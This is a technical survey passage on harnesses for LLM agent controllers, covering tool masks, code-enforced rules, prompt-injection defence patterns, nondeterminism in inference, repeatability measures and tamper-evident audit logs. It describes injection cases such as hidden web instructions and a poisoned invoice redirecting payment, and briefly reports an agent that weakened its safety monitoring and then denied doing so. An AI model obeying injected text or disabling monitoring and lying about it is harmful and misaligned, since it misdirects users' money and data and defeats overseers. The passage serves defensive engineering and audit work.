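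A mask can also affect whether the model calls a tool at all. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports both gains and losses from masks that allowed only valid tool names. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's share of correct tool choices rose from 49.5% to 78.1% because the mask eliminated errors of form. On another, the reliability score of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the mask led the model to name a tool when none was suitable. The list of allowed names included "None", so providing that option does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) documents the opposite failure in a production system where developers had required both tool calls and a final answer in a set format. The mask for the answer blocked the tokens needed for a tool call, and several models stopped calling tools.

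### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

A prompt can forbid an action, and code can make it impossible or catch it afterwards. Ahn and Kim compared prompt rules, code enforcement and an external filter that could pass, redact or refuse an answer but had no template to replace it with. All three conditions used Claude Sonnet 4, run three times on each of the same 40 questions.

| Condition | Runs in which a breach reached the reader | Useful answers |
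|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 30 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| External filter | 0 of 120 | 88 of 120 |
| Harness with template answers | 0 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Ahn and Kim conclude that only enforcement inside the harness preserved both safety and usefulness. It clearly outperformed the prompt, but its advantage over the filter depends on what counts as useful. The prompt-only condition scored 120 despite its 30 breaches, so the measure evidently did not deduct for them. Of the 32 answers lost to the filter, 28 were replies to questions meant to provoke a breach, such as a demand for a target price. Some firms would accept a refusal to such questions. The filter also refused four ordinary questions, which is a clearer drawback, but a difference that small could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

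Code could build the template answers without a model because the system already held 113 approved claims about the companies. A controller with an open-ended task rarely has such a safe default, and in the briefing example the nearest equivalent is `ask_human`. The provoking questions also followed only two patterns, a request for investment advice and a request for internal records, so finding zero breaches is weak evidence about breaches in wording that the checks do not anticipate. To verify that the checks could reject a faulty run, Ahn and Kim broke one property at a time in a valid run, for example by removing a source or swapping the company, and the responsible check caught each of the seven faults.

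Wang and Sang's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B is closer to a controller's situation, because it concerns which operation the model names. The model had 100 programming problems to solve and one tool, `run_tests`. It often called the function that the problem had asked it to write, such as `can_form_word`, as if that were a tool. Wang and Sang tried several remedies:

| Interface | Problems with a call to the wrong tool |
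|---|---|
| Brief tool description | 23 of 100 |
| More detailed schema | 22 of 100 |
| Prompt with a structure for reasoning | 59 of 100 |
| The model's official template | 22 of 100 |
| Official template with strict mode | 0 of 100 |

Better descriptions made almost no difference, and the reasoning prompt made matters much worse. Strict mode, which constrains the model's output during generation, removed the error. Compared with the official template alone, it also raised the number of problems with a valid tool run from 73 to 97 and the number solved from 44 to 61.

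The zero follows from the method, since strict mode rules out every name except `run_tests`. The 17 additional solved problems are more informative, because they show that this model could use the tool well once it could no longer call a wrong name. With a single tool, however, the only permitted name was always the right one. A mask over seven actions would also prevent invented names, but it could push the controller towards the wrong action. The experiment covers one small model and the first 100 problems of a set, not a random sample.

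More valid calls do not always lead to better results. In a separate experiment with a 7B model, Wang and Sang replaced a mismatched parser, and tool runs during training rose from 10 to 16,844, but they found no improvement on problems held back for testing.

### Controllers that never see tool results

A short action list limits what an attacker can make a controller do, but the attacker may still influence which action it picks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. A web page could contain an instruction to report that all claims are confirmed, and if the briefing's researcher reports this to the controller, the controller may skip a needed step.

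Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe the action-selector pattern in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The model translates a request into one or more predefined calls, and the results go to the user or to other code but never back to the model. They compare the pattern to a switch statement, which picks one of several prepared branches in a program. In their example, a customer service bot can fetch a link to the last order or refer the customer to the right settings page. Text hidden in an order record cannot redirect the bot because the model never reads the record. The model does read the customer's message, so a malicious message can still affect its choice, but only among the listed actions.

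The briefing controller has a fixed action set, but it reads the checker's report before choosing its next call, so it is not an action selector in this sense. An action selector would have to choose every call based only on the original request. It could not send the researcher back for claim 4, because it would not receive the checker's report that claim 4 had failed.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe drawbacks of this restriction in two of their case studies. For an assistant that finds and sorts files, prepared commands would shift most of the work to the developers and lose most of the benefit of using a model, its ability to search by meaning. For a shop's chatbot, a list of acceptable requests would block harmless requests that the developers had not thought of.

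They also describe less restrictive designs. In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of calls before it reads any outside data. A malicious calendar entry then cannot add a call to the plan, but it can still change the text of an email that the plan already includes. In another design, a separate model without tools reads each untrusted document and may return only a restricted value, such as yes or no.

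The briefing system could use the same idea by limiting the checker's report to `fail` and the number 4. A malicious press release might still cause the checker to pass a false claim, but it could not send instructions to the controller. However, the controller would no longer receive the information that the 14% belonged to one division.

Girrens and Wang measured how such protection affects task completion. Their planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs and receives no tool results. They tested it with a small model on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks such as handling email, booking travel and making bank transfers. The system completed 53.0% of tasks without an attack, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang then added a check that follows untrusted data through the plan and rejects any plan that would feed it into a sensitive operation. No attack succeeded after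 that, but the system completed only 29.0% of tasks. Many ordinary tasks require an agent to act on outside data, and the check rejected about half of all plans.

The drop to 29.0% is due to the data check alone, because the planner saw no results in either condition. Another of their tests comes closer to measuring the effect of hiding results. In a version of the benchmark where later requests build on earlier ones, they let the planner read the stored results of earlier requests. The share of completed tasks rose only from 62.5% to 65.9%, but the planner still could not see results from the request it was working on, which a controller like the briefing's would need most.

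### What passes every check

A controller can do the wrong thing even when every call it makes is valid. In dos Reis and Dravid's work, a language model operated the simulated microscope in 15 tests and passed 12 to 15 of them, depending on the run. One small model repeatedly failed three tests because it sometimes put the steps of a task in the wrong order. A schema does not catch this error, since each call may be valid on its own. A stage check can catch it if the developers have specified the order.

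Values within the permitted range can also be wrong for a particular case. The microscope's schema allows exposures of up to 60 seconds, even if the specimen can't withstand them. For this reason, dos Reis and Dravid call the property "bounded execution" rather than "safety". They rely on other layers, such as hardware interlocks and operator approval, to prevent damage to specimens. Girrens and Wang describe a similar gap in a payment system, where an agent retrieves an invoice in which an attacker has inserted their own account number. The agent follows the plan the user intended and the number has the right format, but the money goes to the attacker.

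Calls that are harmless on their own can do damage in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that has committed to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injected instruction could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The effective action set therefore includes leaking a file, even though no command on the list does that by itself. Developers can forbid such a sequence once they have thought of it, but they can easily miss one, as the `retry` loophole in the briefing example shows.

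Sometimes the harness cannot determine whether a call took effect. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, examines a request that reaches a server and succeeds, but whose response is lost on the way back. The agent receives only a timeout, just as it would if the request had failed. It should retry only if the request failed, but because the two cases look identical to it, it retries with the same probability $p$ in both. If the request succeeded, the agent duplicates the effect with probability $p$. If the request failed, the agent leaves the task undone with probability $1 - p$. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, however capable the model is.

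The harness sketch at the start of this section has this weakness because it treats a missing result as an error and lets the controller try again. A second `ask_researcher` would only waste tokens, but if `accept` also emailed the briefing to clients, they could receive it twice. The usual remedy is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. For example, the harness can attach an identifier to each request, and the server can ignore a request whose identifier it has already processed.

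Wang tested this and other improvements with three current models. Each comparison changed only the interface and kept the task, fault and model the same. Interfaces with protections such as idempotency reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Stronger checks at execution reduced unsafe actions, such as changes based on outdated data or withdrawn permission, by 50.0 points. These figures apply only when the fault occurs. Wang caused the faults deliberately, mostly in simulated systems, and did not estimate how common they are in practice. In a smaller test with a real database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe actions, while the stronger ones produced none.

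A separate check of whether the requested change had happened reduced false final reports by 27.8 points on average. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already avoided these errors by reporting its results more cautiously.

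## Whether a fixed action set makes runs repeat

The stage table blocks unchecked drafts, but two runs of the briefing system on the same company can still take different routes and produce different texts.

### Sampling, rounding and batches

Developers can control sampling fairly easily. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent whose model gives four possible actions scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, these scores become probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the agent takes the first action, looking up the order, in about two thirds of runs. At temperature 0.5 the probability of that action rises to 87%, and at zero the agent always takes it. Developers who want a higher temperature can instead fix the seed of the random number generator so that it produces the same draws in each run.

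Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce slightly different scores. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model computes its scores from very long sums, which the chip splits into parts. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits each sum. The scores can therefore change slightly with how busy the server is.

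Horace He gave this explanation in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. According to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent answers, including models that do not run on graphics chips.

A change in the last digits affects the output only when two tokens have almost the same score. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. The highest-scoring next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions overall. When they ran the texts alone twice, nothing changed. In a further comparison, 320 positions changed in bfloat16 (a common 16-bit number format),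 45 in the more precise float16, and none in 32-bit arithmetic, which takes about twice the memory and computation.

A test at a single prompt length can miss the effect of batch size on scores. With 512-token texts, the gap between the two best scores stayed exactly the same at every batch size tested. With 384-token texts, more than half of the gaps changed at batch sizes of 8 and 16.

A controller that picks from a list writes fewer tokens where such a change can occur. Suppose every token has a 0.19% chance of changing. If each action name is one token and the controller writes nothing else, five choices contain a change in about 1% of runs. Five free-form instructions of 50 tokens each contain one in 38% of runs. Larger models and other servers have different rates, so these figures illustrate only the effect of length. The advantage shrinks if the controller writes out its reasoning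 before each call. At the same rate, a worker's reply of 500 tokens has a 61% chance of containing a change, whatever the controller does.

### Deterministic inference

Two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have a mode that fixes the order of additions for every batch size, but it can be slow. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 11 requests at once and generated 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the rate fell to 415 because the slower mode applied to the whole batch. Their alternative generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in a fixed arrangement, and returns to the last matching token if the results differ. Requests that do not need determinism skip the second computation.

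Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the built-in modes restrict more than they need to. Many fast routines already add up a request's numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch, so much of the variation comes from how the server chooses between routines. Detent fixes the values that determine this choice. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes. Xin and colleagues also found that, with SGLang's standard settings, a change in load altered the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

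The built-in modes also do not always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared models' raw scores bit by bit under different batches, prompt splits and uses of stored intermediate results. Three of the four deterministic configurations matched in every test with Llama3.1-8B, but all four had mismatches in every category with Gemma3-4B. Their own engine, which has a machine-checked proof of determinism, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

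Companies that run their own models can therefore remove the numerical variation, but they need to test the exact model and settings they use. Customers of a hosted model cannot choose the batches, and Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed usually does not solve the problem for these customers.

### Changes outside the model

Identical arithmetic repeats a run only if the model's input is also identical at every step. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation by the layer at which they enter. In the briefing system, they could look like this:

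| Layer | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The controller picks `ask_writer` instead of `ask_researcher` | Temperature zero or a fixed seed |
| Serving | A larger batch reverses a near-tie | Deterministic inference |
| Context | The prompt contains today's date | Freeze the prompt |
| Parsing and control flow | A worker times out and the harness retries | Fix the parser, the checks and the timing |
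| Tools | A search finds a newer press release | Supply stored results |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes two ways to repeat a run. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a difference may come from the agent or from changed data. In a controlled replay, the agent receives stored or simulated responses, so any remaining difference comes from the agent or its model server. The agent may make a call it did not make the first time, so a harness that uses stored responses also needs a rule for calls without one, such as ending the comparison there.

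### How one difference spreads

A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so one changed token changes the input for all that follow. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to a model one at a time and then again under normal load, with 512 tokens of output each. The two outputs were typically identical for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

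In an agent, the same thing happens with actions. Suppose the briefing controller calls the writer first in one run and the researcher first in another. The writer's drafts are then based on different material, the checker rejects different claims, and the transcripts differ from then on. The stage table limits this divergence somewhat, because two runs with different drafts can both be in Failed and so have the same actions available. But the controller's probabilities depend on the whole transcript, so it may still choose a different action in each run.

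Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that runs that diverged first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time, and suggests monitoring only those steps. But the easy tasks in that study took about two calls on average and the hard ones three, so the runs had few later steps at which to diverge. The figure may be much lower for a controller that makes thirty calls.

### Levels of agreement

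Whether two runs count as the same depends on which parts of them one compares. Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels, shown here with examples from the briefing:

| Level | What has to match | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final outcome | One run ends with `accept`, the other with `stop` |
| Set of tools | Which tools appear at all | Only one run calls `ask_human` |
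| Order of tools | Names, order and repetitions | One run calls the researcher twice |
| Arguments | The order of tools and their inputs | The researcher looks up claim 4 in one run and claim 5 in the other |
| Results | All of the above and the replies | The researcher finds different sources |

The last four levels are nested. If two runs agree in their arguments, they also agree in the order and set of tools, but the reverse need not hold. The decision is separate, because runs can reach the same decision by different routes, and taking the same route doesn't guarantee the same decision.

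Let $\phi$ be the part of the trace that a comparison uses, and let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the traces of $k$ trials of the same case $q$. Khatchadourian calls a case unanimous if all its trials agree:

$$U_\phi(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi(R_1) = \phi(R_2) = \dots = \phi(R_k) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The unanimity rate is the average of $U_\phi(q)$ over all cases. A rate of 84% means that all trials agreed on 84% of cases, not that 84% of individual trials matched.

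This rate depends on the number of trials. If the trials are independent and outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, then

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = \sum_i p_i^k$$

With a 90/10 split between two outcomes, three trials all agree 73% of the time ($0.9^3 + 0.1^3$), and eight trials all agree only 43% of the time. The system is equally variable in both cases, but eight trials have more chances to differ.

Other measures give different numbers for the same system. With a 90/10 split between success and failure, two trials agree 82% of the time on average, however many trials there are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of success and failure as $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The same split then scores 0.64. Calling an agent "80% consistent" therefore means little without the measure, the level and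 the number of trials.

A few identical runs are also weak evidence that the next one will match. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) requires about 60 trials in a row without a miss to establish, with 95% confidence, that an agent makes a certain choice at least 95% of the time. By the same calculation, three identical trials rule out only probabilities of that choice below 37%, and eight rule out those below 69%.

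### Agents with fixed tool lists

Yagubyan ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 office tasks, which gave 1,140 traces. The models had a fixed list of ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email search, which always returned the same result for the same input. The models sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so their outputs could vary between runs.

To compare the order of tool calls in two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. He divided that count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracted the result from 1. If one briefing run calls the researcher, writer and checker and then accepts, and another does the same but with an extra writer call at the start, their similarity is 0.8. Under unanimity, the same pair would count as a disagreement.

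The average similarity was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. Final answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The similarity of arguments was lower for vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" (0.52) than for the other tasks (0.72). Many of the differing arguments were search queries, date formats and message texts. A schema that allows only a few fixed values would prevent most such differences, but Yagubyan did not vary the schemas.

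Runs were also more often correct when the order of tools was more stable. When the similarity in order was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Consistency of arguments was not clearly related to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that a stable order can indicate reliability when the right answer is unknown. However, part of the relationship comes from the scoring, because a run could be correct only if the agent had called all necessary tools, so a run that skipped one counted as both different and wrong.

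Khatchadourian's study covers 2,957 recorded runs on two synthetic financial tasks. In one, the agent investigates a suspicious transaction with three tools and decides to escalate, dismiss or investigate further. In the other, it handles an error in business data with six tools and decides to repair, escalate or quarantine the record. In 2,557 of the runs, across eleven configurations, the agent called tools from these fixed lists. The other 400 runs came from a model that wrote text without calling any tools, so its sequence of tool calls was empty, and therefore identical, every time.

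The table gives unanimity rates for the tool-calling configurations in per cent:

| Model | Trials per case | Transactions: decision | Transactions: order | Data errors: decision | Data errors: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 92 | 84 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68 | 66 | 94 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68 | 41 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 44 | 84 | 26 |
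| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 44 | 64 | 20 |

On data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision across runs in 84% of cases, but it used the same set of tools in only 56% and called them in the same order in only 26%. On transactions, it used the same set of tools every time, and the runs differed only in the order or number of calls. That may be harmless if the agent makes the same three lookups in a different order.

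In three transaction cases, by contrast, GPT-OSS used the same sequence of tools in all eight trials but did not always reach the same decision. An auditor who compared only the tool names would have missed the differences in its decisions.

Trials that end in the same decision can still differ in what the agent did. In one of Sonnet's cases, a record with a negative trade price, all three trials ended with "quarantine", but the agent called the tool that escalates the problem to a person only in the first. This difference is important to a bank, and it can't be seen from the final label. It is also unclear whether the model chose the label each time, because the software entered "quarantine" by default when it could not find a decision in the model's answer, and the records do not mark these cases.

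The figures do not support a ranking of the models. Sonnet and GPT-OSS both have 84% for decisions on data errors, but Sonnet had three trials per case and GPT-OSS had eight. If every case had the same split between two decisions, Sonnet's 84% would correspond to about 63% with eight trials. The drop would be smaller if the disagreements were concentrated in a few cases. The requests also set the temperature to zero for the local models and Gemini but left it at the provider's default for Claude, so some of Claude's variation is probably ordinary sampling. All these models are well behind the current ones.

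Both studies show that a fixed action set alone does not make runs repeat. They cannot show how much it helps, because neither included agents that wrote their instructions freely.

### A state machine with one tool per stage

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested a much stricter harness on two tasks. One was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, four of which had invalid data, and the other was to classify ten contract clauses. Both had four stages in a fixed order: load the data, validate them, calculate or classify, and write a report. Two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, each did both tasks 100 times under each condition at a low temperature.

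In the baseline condition, the models called tools without further restrictions. The harness added a state machine, a single permitted tool for each stage, a check of every tool's output, and a limited number of retries. With one tool per stage, the model has no choice of action, so the system is closer to a fixed script than to the briefing controller. In a third condition, the model also had to submit its plan as a list of stages and tools before calling any tool. The harness compared the list with the state machine and prompted the model again if they did not match.

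Dhage's main measure is the share of runs whose complete trace, including the plan, exactly matches the most common trace in the group:

| Task | Model | Baseline | Harness | Harness with checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 |
| Contract | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 |
| Loans | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 |
| Contract | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 |

The harness without the plan check improved one cell, worsened two and had no clear effect on the fourth. Dhage reports p-values of 0.006 for the improvement and 0.038 and below 0.001 for the two declines. A standard two-sided test of the same proportions gives higher p-values of about 0.07, 0.08 and 0.01, so only Gemma's decline on the contract is fairly clear.

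The apparent gains and losses in repeatability depended mostly on which wording of the model's plan happened to be common in a group of 100 runs. The model wrote this plan in its own words before starting, and the first version of the harness recorded it but did not restrict it. One run might contain "load_document" and another "Load Document", and the measure counted them as different even if every later step was the same. In successful runs, the tools, stages and final outputs already matched almost perfectly, with or without the harness.

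With the checked plan, three cells reached 1.000 and one reached 0.980. The abstract lists 1.000 for all four, which contradicts the paper's table. In the two runs that did not match, Qwen failed to call the required tool even after retries.

This improvement comes at least partly from a change in what the harness recorded. Once a plan passed the check, the harness logged the approved list of stages and tools instead of the model's own text. These tasks allow only one order, so every accepted plan produced the same entry. Dhage describes this as a deliberate way to keep differences in wording out of the measurement. The check also could not have made the order of tools more regular, because each stage already permitted only one tool.

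A simple control would be to recalculate the rates after converting the earlier runs' plans to the same standard form, or after leaving plans out of the comparison. Most of the gain would probably appear without any new runs, since everything except the plan already matched closely. Task success also had little room to improve, as it was 97% to 100% before the check and 98% to 100% with it.

Ignoring the wording can still be reasonable. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, treat two results as equivalent if they agree in the properties that later steps of a process use. If no later step depends on a plan's wording, differences in wording don't matter in practice. But Mandl and colleagues require developers to define these properties before the run, and a fair comparison has to apply the same definition to every condition. Khatchadourian likewise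 warns against dropping fields from a record just to raise the agreement score.

The complete harness had the following costs:

| Task | Model | Tokens compared with baseline | Time compared with baseline | Time compared with harness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Qwen | −14.8% | −14.2% | −12.1% |
| Contract | Qwen | −16.7% | −24.7% | −21.2% |
| Loans | Gemma | −15.9% | +47.0% | +23.6% |
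| Contract | Gemma | −16.5% | +41.4% | +14.7% |

The plan check added 2% to 5% more tokens, but the rest of the harness saved more. Dhage suspects that Gemma was slower because the harness rejected its plans more often, but did not count the rejections. After the first 50 runs per cell, Gemma was only 14.4% slower on loans and 5.2% slower on the contract than with the harness alone. Dhage takes the larger delays after 100 runs as a sign that the effect is robust. They could also mean that the shared service handling the requests was slower during the later runs.

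The experiment gives some support to fixed lists, though not in the way a reader might infer from its headline numbers. Two small models with a list of tools and a low temperature nearly always followed the same order without a state machine when the task had only one sensible order. Sonnet usually changed the order from run to run when it investigated data errors, a task with several reasonable orders.

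### Playing back a stored run

In some systems, "replay" does not run any model or tool again. In *R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026), the harness checks each action against a schema, stores its inputs and outputs, and later reconstructs the run from the stored outputs. The reconstruction matches the original run exactly as long as the storage works, so it is not evidence that the model would make the same choices again.

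Sureshkumar tested this on one five-step workflow, which trains a simple classifier on breast cancer data. A fixed script, an ordinary agent and an agent restricted by the new harness each ran five to ten times, and all three reached 98.77% accuracy. The results table lists the ordinary agent's runs as variable and the restricted agent's as identical. However, the restricted agent also received a list of the actions it had already taken. The ordinary agent did not, which alone could have made its choices less stable.

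Stored outputs are more useful for controlled changes. A developer can keep the results of the first three steps, change one setting in the fourth, and rerun from there, so any difference arises in the fourth step or later. In the briefing system, a developer could test what the controller does after a failed check without paying for new research and a new draft each time.

### Frontier models of 2026

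Newer models still vary between runs, and stable average scores can hide this variation. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability, which they define to include consistency, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with tools on business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks had different outcomes in the two rounds. Across all three rounds, it completed 85.5% of tasks on average and 78.2% every time.

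*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming tasks. Of the models tested, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score but the most variable results on individual tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, compared with 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, while Opus 5.5 did so on 9. However, Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Repeatability is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model when the user can make several attempts and check them.

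These agents wrote code or operated complex software, so their tasks left much more room for variation than a short list of actions does. *CatchBench* (2026) is closer to a single choice by a controller, because the model has to name one step in the record of another agent's run. When the test was repeated, Claude Opus 5 named a different step in 9 of 126 cases, although its score stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra did so in 6 of 126. If 5% to 7% of a controller's choices changed between runs, and the changes were independent, two runs of ten choices each would match completely about half the time.

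In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents extracted values from technical datasheets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 received the same verdict on all 25 claims in every repeat, while a Qwen model did so on only 13, because different runs ended without a submission. For the two frontier models, the harness blocked certain tools until the agent had submitted its extraction. Before this change, Claude used such a tool too early in 80% of cases and GPT-5.1 in all of them. The restriction reliably enforced this order, but it may not explain the stable verdicts. Both models passed every claim each time, so the task may have been easy for them. The Qwen runs also took place before the restriction existed.

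## What the log records and what an auditor can recover

Even a strict harness rarely makes runs identical, so an auditor has to use a run's trace to find out what happened in it. The log is the collection of traces the harness stores. How much an auditor can recover from it depends largely on what the harness recorded during each run.

### What an entry should contain

Suppose the checker has rejected claim 4 and the controller tries to accept the draft anyway. The harness refuses and adds an entry like this one:

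| Field | Value | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07, by the harness's clock | To tell whether an approval came before the action it covers |
| State before the call | Stage Failed, hash of draft 2, link to the full context | To see what the controller had in front of it |
| Allowed actions | `ask_researcher`, `ask_writer`, `ask_human`, `stop` | To see what else it could have done |
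| Chosen action | `accept` | To count and compare choices |
| Arguments | None | To see, for other calls, which claim or task was involved |
| Decision | Rejected, not allowed in Failed | To separate attempts from events |
| Result | None | To see what the next choice had to go on |
| Versions | Model, prompt, schemas, stage table | To know which system made the choice |
| Previous entry | Hash of the entry before | To detect later changes |

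A hash is a short value that a program computes from a piece of data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical.

An auditor can learn little from the stage alone about why the controller acted as it did, because the controller's probabilities depend on the whole transcript. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that saves the complete context before every model call, along with the request it sends to the provider. Complete contexts take up a lot of space because each repeats most of the one before. If every call adds 1,000 tokens, the contexts of a thirty-call run contain 465,000 tokens, of which only 30,000 are new. A harness can avoid this repetition by storing each piece of text once and listing only the hashes in the log entry.

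The list of allowed actions also helps an auditor check the harness. If an entry in Failed lists `accept` as available, the harness used the wrong table. Developers need the same list to estimate from the log how a different controller would have performed.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for tool-using agents, requires the trace to include a permission decision for every attempted call and to mark the outcome of each denied call as cancelled. Without that mark, an auditor counting accepted drafts would include the one above.

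Versions matter because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. The tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* therefore stores both the model name it requested and the name the provider reports, though neither proves that the model was unchanged. *PACE* (2026), on enforcing permissions for agents, also records hashes of prompts and policy settings. In the briefing system, the prewritten instructions to the workers need version numbers too, because the trace contains only `find_source` and the developers may have since changed the wording that the researcher received.

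Current logs often lack some of these fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a program checked existing agent traces against rules about sequences of events. The traces rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. General rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the program could not determine whether anyone had approved a risky action.

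### Why the harness writes the log

An auditor could not rely on a log written by the agent itself. The model may misreport what it read or why it acted, as Shah and Kathrotia point out. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported. An agent can also give a wrong account for more ordinary reasons, for example because the harness has shortened its context and removed the step in question.

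Attackers can also exploit self-reporting. In the study of existing traces, a simple check of where content came from relied on text inside the tool's output, so one planted line defeated it in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working once the program matched each result to the call that had produced it, which only the code that runs the calls can do reliably.

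Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness write every record and append it to a store that the agent cannot modify. An agent may still act outside the harness, for example by opening a network connection from inside a shell, or flood the log with so many events that important ones get lost. A fixed action set without a shell makes it much harder to act outside the harness.

### Hash chaining

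An append-only store protects the log from the agent but not from a person with access to the disk. Hash chaining makes later changes visible by including each entry's hash in the next entry. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $\Vert$ joins two pieces of data and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\Vert\, h_{i-1})$$

Here are three entries from the briefing run, with invented four-character hashes. The common function SHA-256 gives 64 characters.

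| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ask_checker`: claim 4 fails | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | `accept`: rejected | 3fa1 | 8b20 |
| 3 | `ask_researcher`, `find_source`, claim 4: source found | 8b20 | d95c |

Suppose an employee later changes entry 2 to `ask_human` to hide the attempt to accept a failed draft. The hash of entry 2 becomes e417, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 8b20, so the two no longer match. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch.

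A careful employee would recompute entry 3 as well. The chain would then be consistent and end in, say, 1f6e. An auditor can detect this only if they know that the chain used to end in d95c. The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside its control, or sign it with a key that the employee does not have. Shah and Kathrotia mention a system that can publish such hashes on a public ledger. If the company sends a hash once a day, an employee can still rewrite that day's entries before the hash goes out.

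If the last hash is stored securely, an auditor can use the chain to verify that nobody has since changed, removed or reordered the entries. The chain doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an event that the harness never recorded leaves no gap. To look for missing events, an auditor can compare the log with other records, such as the model provider's count of requests or a mail server's list of sent messages. The chain also doesn't prove that the entries are true, because the checker may have passed a false claim.

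### Was every draft checked before it was accepted?

With discrete calls, a short program can answer this question for every run in the log:

```python
def accepted_without_check(trace):
    passed = set()
    violations = []
    for entry in trace:
        if entry.worker == "checker" and entry.result == "pass":
            passed.add(entry.draft_hash)
        if entry.action == "accept" and entry.executed:
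            if entry.draft_hash not in passed:
                violations.append(entry)
    return violations
```

The program collects the hash of every draft that passed a check and reports any accepted draft whose hash is not among them. It identifies checks by which worker replied rather than which action the controller chose, because `retry` can also run the checker. It compares hashes because the calls would still be in the right order if somebody edited the draft between the check and the acceptance, even though the published text would be unchecked.

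The stage table already forbids unchecked drafts, so the query tests whether the harness enforced that rule. With small changes to the query, an auditor can also count how often the controller tried to accept a failed draft, or find uses of the `retry` loophole by listing drafts that failed one check and passed another with the same hash.

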